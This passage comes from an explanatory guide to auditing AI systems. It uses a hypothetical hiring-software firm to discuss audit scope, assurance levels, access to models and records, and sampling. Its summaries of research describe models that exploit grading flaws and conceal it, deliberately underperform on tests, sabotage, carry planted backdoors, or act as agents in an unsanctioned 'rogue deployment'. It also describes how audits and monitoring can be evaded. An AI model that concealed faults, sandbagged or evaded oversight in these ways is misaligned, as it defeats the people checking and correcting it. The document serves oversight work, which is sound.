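*Unaudited systems.* A developer may have dozens of models and versions in use, and an auditor tends to examine the best known. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company as of 15 July 2026, when its most capable model was one it called "Model 2" and used only internally. An audit of the models on sale would have missed it. METR asked for internal models in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026), that agents at work inside AI companies plausibly had the ability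 and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Tests of a public chatbot could not have supported that conclusion. Osterby might similarly have a special version for the supermarket chain, with instructions that no standard test uses.

The same model can behave differently after someone edits its instructions, loosens a filter, gives it a new tool or sends some users' requests to a cheaper model. An auditor who tests Osterby's software on its default settings learns little about how it behaves for an employer that changed them in March. Versions of a model can also differ. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo Research tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with its grader against the developer's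 wishes 40% of the time, compared with 87% for a late version. If an audit report names "o3" but not the version tested, readers could apply its findings to a version for which they are badly wrong.

Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* recounts that Boeing had put updated control software into service without adequately reviewing how it fitted the aircraft, and that pilots lacked training in countering the software's errors.

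Osterby's software could fail in a similar but much less dramatic way. Suppose a model audit finds that women score on average one point lower than men on a 100-point scale, which looks negligible. A separate review of the interface finds that it shows recruiters only the top 5% of applicants, which looks like ordinary practice. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, and equal numbers of men and women apply, recruiters will see about 6.02% of the men and 3.98% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.66, well below 0.8, although neither part looked faulty by itself. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use.

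An audit that covers only a company's public service can miss badly protected internal storage. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested. Osterby could have a secure login page and still keep 120,000 applications in a folder that every contractor can open. If those contractors can also edit the ranking instructions, they could make the ranking unfair.

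### What a review of 58 documents found

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the review that best supports the sceptics, covers audits that examine more than an AI system's individual parts. The reviewers searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. They removed duplicates, screened the rest and kept 58 on how an AI system's components, users and surroundings work together. Healthcare was the most common field, and seven documents concerned hiring.

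Of the 58 documents, 38 (65.5%) proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. Only 26 used the word "auditor", most often without giving the auditor's position or qualifications. The reviewers report that nearly 75% took an internal approach, but they give no exact number for the audits that lacked an independent auditor. Fewer than 5%, or at most two documents, referred to an established standard or certification.

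Even in this selection, the reviewers found that "many" documents tested a component instead of examining the system, but they gave no number. One team claimed to audit AI systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the model's performance, such as the share of real cancers it detects (its sensitivity). A hospital also needs to know whether a doctor sees the warning and acts on it. Technical performance was the most common subject, covered in 69% of the documents. Only 10.3% checked whether the parts were compatible, and 6.9% checked whether anyone had clear authority to overrule the system.

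These figures should be read with some caution, because a proposal has no auditor to name unless its writers specify one, and the search ended before the embedded evaluations of 2026. But one finding applies directly to Osterby. When a company had built its product on another company's general-purpose model, audits usually treated the model and the product separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a risk between them.

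### The four assurance levels

A reader also needs to know how thorough the audit was. Accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers, each requiring deeper access than the one below it. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an audit can reach a high level and still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

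| Level | Duration | Main methods | What it could detect | What it could still miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1**, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; some red-teaming; reading documents; interviews about governance | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Achievable now |
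| **AAL-2**, moderate | Months at least | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; confirming that the audited model is the one in use; reading decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Faults outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
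| **AAL-3**, high | Several years | Continuous automated monitoring; study of the models' inner workings; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| **AAL-4**, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections; several teams working independently; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

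The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because the two lower levels are designed mainly to catch mistakes and the two upper ones to catch lies as well. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, while an AAL-4 auditor, like an arms inspector verifying a treaty, assumes that it might be using plenty of money and skill to do so.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and higher levels cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

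A single assurance level for a whole company can hide uneven work, for example if the auditor spent months on one model and an afternoon on security. The report should therefore give a level for each part of the audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a stricter rule for its four ratings, under which the weakest stage of a system's life determines the overall result.

### Was AAL-2 ready in 2026?

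The AAL-2 forecast depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. Its timing was somewhat optimistic. The nearest thing to an AAL-2 audit came in the autumn, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work, but no payment.

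METR's eleven weeks and fifteen interviews are roughly what AAL-2 calls for, but METR studied only one question, while an AAL-2 audit would also cover matters such as security, incidents and release decisions. The answer remained uncertain despite METR's deep access. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

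METR's other autumn work was closer to AAL-1. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of that report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. Brundage and colleagues had counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

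Protection for trade secrets also advanced on a small scale. In August, AVERI, the institute Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. However, MINT Research reports that AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

By early December 2026, a few months later than forecast, one developer had given outsiders the time and access that AAL-2 requires. But nobody appears to have published an AAL-2 audit of a whole company. The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will probably have to start at AAL-1. Anyone who receives a report marked AAL-2 should check which practices the auditor examined besides the models.

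### Two scope statements for Osterby

Osterby's lawyers might offer the employers this scope:

> The auditor will test version 4 of the ranking model for sex discrimination, using Osterby's standard instructions and 2,000 sample applications that Osterby supplies. The auditor will report whether the results comply with Osterby's fairness policy.

The audit would miss most of the ways the software could harm an applicant, although its narrow scope sounds precise and a competent firm could finish the work in two weeks. Osterby could even present the offer as normal for the industry, because New York City's law on hiring algorithms also has a narrow scope.

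| Harm | Why the narrow audit would miss it |
|---|---|
| Applicants lose points for their age, a disability or a career gap | The scope names only sex |
| An employer deletes the instruction to ignore career gaps | The auditor tests only the standard instructions |
| The supermarket chain's special version ranks women lower | The scope names only version 4 |
| A small gap in scores becomes a large gap in the top 5% | The auditor examines scores, not the list that recruiters see |
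| An applicant hides text in a CV to win a high score and displaces somebody honest | Osterby chooses the sample applications and has no reason to include such a CV |
| A contractor copies applicants' data or edits the ranking instructions | Security is outside the scope |
| Women reach the shortlist at three-quarters of the men's rate | The auditor may find this, but Osterby's policy allows any ratio of 0.6 or more |

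An adequate statement is longer:

> The auditor will examine the ranking software as employers use it, including the supplier's model, Osterby's instructions, the settings that employers can change, the ranked list and what recruiters do with it. The audit covers every version in use during 2027, including those built for single customers, at a random sample of US employers. It covers unfair treatment by sex, race, age, disability or career gap, manipulation by applicants, and theft or alteration of data and instructions. It also covers how Osterby approves changes and handles complaints, but not how the supplier trained the model. The auditor will choose the test cases and report separately on compliance with the law, with the 80% test and with Osterby's contracts and policies. The conclusion will rest on samples that the auditor has checked directly, and will assume that Osterby has not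 set out to deceive.

The AALs are for frontier developers, so Osterby's auditor shouldn't claim one. But the sentence about samples and deception gives the reader the same information as an AAL would, and the methods would resemble AAL-2 on a smaller scale. The $180,000 left for the main audit buys 120 days at $1,500 a day, which isn't enough to visit every employer or test every setting. The auditor could visit three employers and test the settings that most customers change, and the report should list what the audit left out.

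The last sentence of the statement, which sets out the exclusion, matters as much as the rest. The academics who audited pymetrics had to leave out the company's other tools because they lacked access, and they thought defining what they were not auditing was just as important as defining what they were. If Osterby's report omits the exclusion, employers will assume that somebody has examined the supplier's training. When the exclusion is in writing, they can ask the supplier for its own evidence and trust the scores less if it refuses.

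## Getting access to systems, records and people

Osterby could sign the employers' scope statement and then give the auditor a single login and a folder of policies. The statement calls for checking every version in use during 2027, which nobody can do from one account. An auditor should work out what access a question requires before agreeing to answer it.

### What each kind of access is for

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, or its activations, the numbers passed between its layers. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune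 it (train it further). "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's information about the model: its training data, code, documents and internal test results.

Brundage and colleagues tie access to their assurance levels, so the table also shows where each kind typically comes in.

| Access | Questions it makes answerable | Place in the assurance levels |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often do women reach the shortlist? Will the model help an ordinary user with a dangerous request? | AAL-1, on several versions, with safety filters on or off |
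| Partial internals | Did this answer really come from the input the auditor sent? Do the model's internal states suggest a lie? | Word probabilities and the model's written reasoning at AAL-1; more at AAL-2 |
| Full weights | Can further training bring out an ability that questions miss? Which part of the model causes a fault? | AAL-3 |
| Training records | Where did a fault come from? Had the model already seen the test questions? | The company's word at AAL-1; samples at AAL-2; all the data at AAL-3 |
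| Computing records | Has the company trained a model that it did not disclose? | Allocation records at AAL-2; cryptographic proof at AAL-3 |
| Internal documents | Did the company follow its release procedure? What did it know about a risk, and when? | A few at AAL-1; safety cases, decision records and incident reports at AAL-2 |
| Staff interviews | Do people work as the policy describes? Who could have stopped a release? | Key staff at AAL-1; several departments at AAL-2; anyone relevant at AAL-3 |

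Extensive access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. An auditor could study a model's weights for a year without learning whether a manager overruled a failed safety test. Osterby doesn't have its supplier's weights, but it can hand over its instructions, logs and customer settings and make its staff available, which would let auditors answer most of the questions in the employers' scope.

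### Whether queries are enough

In early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models relied mainly on queries. Casper and colleagues argue that queries are not enough. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If somebody has planted a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when it reads a particular phrase, an auditor can ask thousands of sensible questions without finding it. An auditor who gets a refusal may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer, and so can't say what would happen if the filter failed. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

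Access to a model's internals gives an auditor better ways to search for faults. Gradients measure how a small change in the input would change the output, so a program can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training only suppressed. Internal states can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics, hundreds of conversations without pandering would still leave some doubt. The auditor would have much stronger grounds for ruling the fault out if no classifier could tell from the model's internal states whether a user was conservative or liberal.

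*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs, at a minimum, the ability to query the system, because queries show how it behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and his co-authors could accept this, since a minimum may not be sufficient. The disagreement is about how much an auditor gains from deeper access, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* found that the gain depends on the task. Its three simulated audits varied how far the auditor could see into a model, how many queries they could make, and how large a neural network they could train to analyse the results.

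One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. With a large enough analysis network, extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be estimated from outputs alone.

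Access mattered far more when a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50, no better than guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those who could see everything inside the model averaged about 0.69. The models were tiny, with five inputs each, so these figures won't apply to a commercial system, but the contrast between the two tasks probably will.

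The remaining task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors who had 100 replies and could see one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by auditors who had 3,000 replies but no internal access. But the detectors had learned to recognise one kind of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. For some kinds of lie, deeper access made the results worse.

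For the shortlist ratio, Osterby's auditor should ask for more queries rather than more access to the model's internals. An auditor who suspects that a developer is faking its answers does need that access.

### Tests in which researchers hid the fault

Researchers can test auditors by training a fault into a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In the best-known experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the hidden objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to queries failed.

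This result supports the argument for deeper access only weakly, because the experiment had one model, one secret and one team limited to queries. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team limited to queries. The experiment also had no model without a secret, so it could not show how often auditors with deep access raise false alarms.

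People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding it. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the results.

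A much larger test favoured querying models over reading their internals. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with its best tool, in which another AI wrote varied passages for the model to continue. None of the tools that read the model's internals did as well, partly because of how the investigator used them. In one case, the internals pointed to programming contests, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The best tool also needs an interface that accepts raw text outside the usual chat format, which ordinary customers may not have.

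Human auditors with deep access can do badly too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. The team had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internals, but it judged only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

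Permission to train the models was still the most useful access the team received. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. But to judge how dangerous a model could be, an auditor needs to measure its full performance more than to prove concealment. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also found that a little extra training can expose hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, though only in controlled settings.

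The most encouraging result came from an easier test, in which nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, asked one researcher, working with an automated auditor, to distinguish three saboteurs from two innocent models. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured it.

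Researchers planted the fault in each of these tests, and accidental faults may be easier or harder to find. Still, the results suggest that auditors who report having "full access" should also say what they did with it.

### Confirming that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor may spend weeks on a copy of a model while customers use a different version. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 check for this with a statistical signature, a pattern in a model's answers that distinguishes it from other models. One way is to ask the audited copy and the public service the same questions many times and compare how often each answer appears.

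Repetition matters because a model may give different answers to the same question. Suppose the audited copy recommends an interview for a certain applicant 70% of the time and a newer version does so 60% of the time. With 100 tries on each, the difference would be only about 1.5 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), which is too little to tell the versions apart. With 1,000 tries on each, it would be about 4.7 times the standard error, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Using many different questions further strengthens the comparison.

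The auditor should run the comparison from accounts that the company can't recognise as the auditor's. Otherwise, the company could send the auditor's queries to the audited version and everyone else's to another. The ten employers are ordinary customers, so the auditor can submit invented applications through their logins and submit the same applications to the audit copy.

Companies can also give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but they don't show which file the servers are running. At AAL-4, hardware attestation would show this by having the chip produce a signed record of the software it runs.

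The audited system has to match the one customers use in its settings as well as its model, so the auditor should compare the instructions, filters, tools and rules for choosing between models on both. Osterby should also have to report when its supplier replaces the model, since the supplier could do so without changing the model's name.

### Protecting secrets without starving the auditor

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Outsiders can use even ordinary queries to train a cheaper imitation of a model or recover some of its training data, and leaked weights are much worse. Privacy law restricts who may see some data, and export controls may keep foreign auditors from seeing some technical details. An auditor with several AI clients could also carry ideas from one to another.

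Some companies have used these concerns to argue for very little access. Casper and colleagues report that Google, lobbying the EU in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated and point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since developers regularly recruit from their competitors. All four developers in METR's early 2026 pilot let METR read their internal models' raw reasoning, so competing developers can accept the same outside evaluator.

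Three kinds of protection can make deeper access safer:

- *On-site review.* Auditors work in a secure room on the company's equipment, and the weights never leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its own experts into nuclear facilities in a similar way.
- *Restricted teams.* Companies negotiating a merger often use a "clean team", a few people who see the confidential material and stay out of decisions where it would give them a conflict of interest. An audit firm could keep such a team away from its work for competitors.
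- *Secure computing.* An interface can run the auditor's analysis on the weights without letting anyone copy them. Alternatively, the auditor can develop a test on a mock model and have it run on the real one. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer chip, can hide the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried enclaves on small systems that were not in commercial use.

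Some apparently harmless combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct a model's weights, so developers need a way to object to particular requests. Someone other than the developer should rule on the objection.

Too much protection can leave an auditor with documents but no access to staff. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He exaggerates, because auditors need documents to check what people tell them. But Osterby's files might contain three release checklists, and only an engineer could tell the auditor that nobody has used two of them since 2025. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

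Follow-up questions can get investigators better data, as they did in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back. Their second report described gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a broader set of transcripts. METR believes this greatly strengthened the final report.

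OpenAI had no obligation to do any of this. METR disclosed that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. An auditor with a contractual right to return would have less reason for this worry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation requires investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

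### Terms to settle before work begins

The contract should cover at least these points:

- for each audit question, the systems, records and people the auditor needs to answer it
- the versions and settings the auditor may test, including internal versions and tests with the filters off, and how the auditor will match them to what customers use
- whether the auditor may fine-tune the model, or have the company do so under supervision
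- the number of queries allowed per day, and who pays for computing
- the staff the auditor may interview without a manager present, and a deadline for answering questions
- where the auditor works, who sees the most sensitive material, and what notes they may keep
- the right to ask for more, and an outsider who can settle disputes within days

The limit on queries is easy to overlook. If Osterby's auditor runs 2,000 pairs of applications ten times each, the 40,000 queries would take 80 days at 500 a day. Computing can be expensive too. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits at OpenAI, twice the ten employers' entire budget.

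Once work starts, several signs suggest that access is inadequate:

- The company chooses the samples or the people to interview.
- Staff will answer only in writing, after lawyers have reviewed the answers.
- Nobody can explain how a set of records was put together or what it leaves out.
- The auditor's account gives different results from a customer's.
- Material arrives so late that the auditor has to drop tests.

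An auditor who can't fix these problems should narrow the conclusion or decline to give one. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor count the refusal against the company, as financial audit standards already allow.

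## Examining documents, records and staff

With those terms in place, Osterby can give its auditor policies, release checklists, test reports, meeting minutes and perhaps certificates. All of these come from Osterby or from someone it paid, so the auditor can rely on them only after connecting them to evidence that would have been hard to fabricate.

### Tracing a claim to what happened

Suppose Osterby's fairness policy requires it to test every version for sex discrimination before release. The auditor asks for the test of version 4 and receives a report dated 3 March 2027. The report is better evidence than the policy because it describes a particular test on a particular day, but an employee could have written it last week. The auditor therefore looks for traces that a real test would have left, such as thousands of requests to the model on that date and the number of the version that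 answered them. The auditor finds these traces, but the release log shows that version 4 went live on 27 February, so Osterby ran the test four days too late.

Next, the auditor talks to the people involved. The engineer who ran the test repeats it on screen while the auditor watches. In a separate interview, the release manager explains what happens when a version fails. If the engineer remembers two failures and the manager has heard of neither, the approval step is probably documented but not followed.

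The auditor's starting point also matters. An auditor who starts with the test reports can check whether they are true, but not whether any are missing. If Osterby released nine versions during the year and has six test reports, all genuine, an auditor working only from the reports will find nothing wrong. Taking each release from the log and asking for its report would reveal the three versions that nobody tested. Accountants work in both directions for the same reason. They match recorded sales to deliveries to catch invented sales, and deliveries to recorded sales to catch hidden ones.

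The same method works for Osterby's other claims.

| Osterby's claim | Record to ask for | What to compare it with | Question for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It strips names before anything reaches the model | The design of the name filter | Requests as the model received them | What happens when a name appears in a reference letter? |
| A manager approves every change to the standard instructions | Signed approvals | The system's own history of changes | Who can make a change when the manager is on holiday? |
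| It answers every complaint within 30 days | The complaints register | The shared mailbox and employers' own files | Which complaints never reach the register? |

Osterby keeps its own logs and could edit them, so records held by an employer or the supplier are stronger evidence. An employee's statement is weak evidence that a policy works but much better evidence that it doesn't, because few people invent faults in their own department.

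### How many records to check

Osterby tells employers that a person reviews every rejection. At the shortlist rates used earlier, with equal numbers of men and women applying, 99,000 of the 120,000 applications a year end in rejection. A program can check all 99,000 log entries for missing reviewer names in minutes, and the auditor should start there. But a name in the log doesn't prove that anyone looked at the application. To check that, the auditor has to compare the entry with the recruiter's login session and the time spent on the page. Checking every record this way would take one person about eight years at ten minutes each, so the auditor draws a random sample.

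Suppose 0.5% of the rejections, or 495, broke the rule. Each record drawn has a 99.5% chance of being sound, so the chance that a sample of 60 contains no breach is 0.995⁶⁰, or about 74%. The auditor would find at least one breach only about 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs a sample large enough that 0.995ⁿ falls to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 598 records

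Examining 598 records at ten minutes each would take about twelve and a half days and cost nearly $19,000 of the $180,000 budget. That is reasonable for a promise this important, but the auditor couldn't afford to do the same for every promise in the files.

The audit report should give the sample size and explain what a clean result rules out. If none of 60 records shows a breach, the auditor can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 4.9%. The software could still have rejected up to about 4,800 people without a human review. A clean sample of 598 records lowers the limit to 0.5%.

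This arithmetic works only if every rejection has the same chance of selection. It fails if Osterby picks the records, or if the auditor saves time by checking records at only a few of Osterby's customers. If Osterby has forty customers and all 495 breaches happened at one of them, an auditor who visits three at random has a 7.5% chance of including that customer, however many records the auditor reads at each.

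The auditor should also deliberately select suspicious records, such as reviews at three in the morning, and exclude them from the estimate of the overall rate. Suppose one recruiter cleared 400 rejections in ten minutes, an average of 1.5 seconds each. Each entry has a name and a time, so Osterby kept its promise as far as the log shows, but the auditor has to ask the recruiter what each "review" involved.

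### Interviews with a scoring system

An auditor who interviews only engineers will learn mostly about code, and two auditors who ask different questions will struggle to compare their results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, published by a team at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2026, presents a four-part prototype for outside assessors that addresses both problems.

The rows of the responsibility matrix are six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities the system affects. The columns are the stages of the system's life, from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it in use. The assessor finds the people in each role and works out how much responsibility they had at each stage. An empty column would be a warning. For example, Osterby might have nobody in charge of monitoring the software after release.

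Interviewers following the protocol ask nearly everyone general questions, such as what tools they used to carry out their responsibilities and what they would change. They also ask leaders what would make them shut the system down, deployers how they know when to go back to an earlier model, and end-users how they turn the system's output into a decision. At Osterby's customers, recruiters would answer the end-user question.

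The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then grades the system on a maturity matrix. Each of the matrix's 41 topics gets one grade for the process and another for the outcome. Two grades are useful because a team can follow a careful process and still build something that doesn't work. The grades are Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. For example, on responding to harm, a team with an untested procedure for withdrawing a faulty model would get Basic for its outcome. It would need to have tested the procedure and assigned roles to reach Intermediate.

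The last part is a report template, with space for the people interviewed, the documents examined, a rating for each stage, an overall rating and recommendations. The lowest rating means the assessor had inadequate access. The ratings above it are for systems that miss the industry's baseline, meet it, or follow best practice. Each recommendation comes from the description of the next rating up, so the company learns what to do next.

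Because the weakest stage determines the overall rating, one Lagging grade among the 82 makes the whole system miss the baseline, even if the fault is in the paperwork. If the assessor lacks the access to grade a topic, the system gets the lowest rating. Read literally, this rule would give Osterby the lowest rating however well it behaved, because it can't show how its supplier collected the training data. Some experts who reviewed the prototype suggested skipping or replacing stages when a company builds on somebody else's model. That would be fairer, as long as the report named the missing stages.

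#### How the team tested it

The Carnegie Mellon team tried the prototype on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, and the team interviewed four people who had worked on it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and the team interviewed seven people, including three end-users. It also presented the prototype to six experts in about ten minutes and asked for their opinions.

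The interviews uncovered problems that tests of a model would have missed. The firm had started the tagging project largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. It had not adequately consulted the tool's intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user had no way to learn how the model affected people further down the line. Three teams had worked on the housing system in turn, and knowledge was lost when people left.

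This evidence is encouraging but weak. The team had used the tagging interviews to design the maturity matrix, so that case was not an independent test of it. The firm had also already retired the tool. More seriously, the team collected no data, performance results or internal documents in either case, so it could not check what people told it. Half of the maturity matrix depends on such material. Under the prototype's own rules, both systems would presumably have received the lowest rating because access was inadequate.

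Nobody from the affected communities took part, and the team found the experts through its contacts and their referrals. The accounting firm PwC, which could profit from a market in AI assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work. The paper discloses most of these limits and describes its evidence as exploratory. A useful next test would be to have two teams grade the same system separately, since some of the experts expected assessors to disagree. One expert couldn't imagine any of their former employers volunteering for such an assessment, so a law or a customer may have to require it.

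### The internal audit that came before it

Much of the prototype builds on an earlier process for companies that audit themselves. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, described it in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) and called it SMACTR, after its stages of Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. During scoping, the company's auditors confirm which principles they will apply and ask whom the product could harm. During mapping, they identify who built each part and how it might fail. They then collect the documents, test the system where the risks look greatest, and decide what the company should fix or whether it should abandon the product.

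The 2020 paper illustrates this with two imaginary clients, one that wants software to screen for child abuse and another that wants photo booths to detect smiles. An auditor should read the documentation before testing, even for the photo booths. Nearly 78% of the faces in their training data belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditor knows to check whether the smile detector works for older customers.

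Raji and her co-authors argued that insiders can examine unfinished products and internal records, while outsiders usually see only a model's outputs, often after it has harmed someone. Embedded evaluators have since weakened this argument, though few companies have any. Internal auditors still depend on their employer for their jobs, and under SMACTR they judge the product against the employer's own principles. The paper presents internal audits as a complement to external ones, partly because they produce documents that outsiders can use. The 2026 prototype keeps SMACTR's interviews and its coverage of a system's whole life, but brings in outsiders, replaces each company's principles with common grades, and uses real systems.

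When documents are missing, SMACTR lets internal auditors write them or make the product team do so. This helps the company but doesn't suit an outside audit, because a document written the week of the audit can't show what people did the year before. An outside auditor should report the original as missing. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the social network from outside with only part of its code, lists the dead ends where the researchers could go no further without engineers or undisclosed settings. Osterby's auditor could keep a similar list and give it to the employers.

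### What certificates and SOC 2 reports attest

Osterby may offer the auditor other assessors' work, such as a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. To be certified, a company needs an AI policy, people with defined responsibilities, methods for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, reviews by senior management and a way to correct failures. The standard also lists controls, and a company can leave some out if it justifies the omission. A certifier reads the documents, checks a sample of what staff actually do, and normally returns every year until the certificate expires after three years. These certificates are fairly new, and ANAB, an American body that accredits certifiers, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba.

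The certificate is evidence that Osterby's management of AI met the standard in the areas the certifier checked, but it doesn't certify the ranking software. The standard sets no minimum shortlist ratio, so Osterby could be certified with a minimum of 0.6 that it chose itself. A good certifier would ask whether Osterby had considered discrimination law, but would not normally measure the ratio. The auditor should also read the certificate's scope, which may be limited to one office or product.

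For a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, a licensed accountant examines a company's controls over its information systems under standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The examination can cover controls related to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. Security is compulsory, but the company chooses which of the others to include. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* describes SOC 2 as an "assertion-based examination", meaning that management states that its controls meet the criteria and the accountant gives an opinion on that statement.

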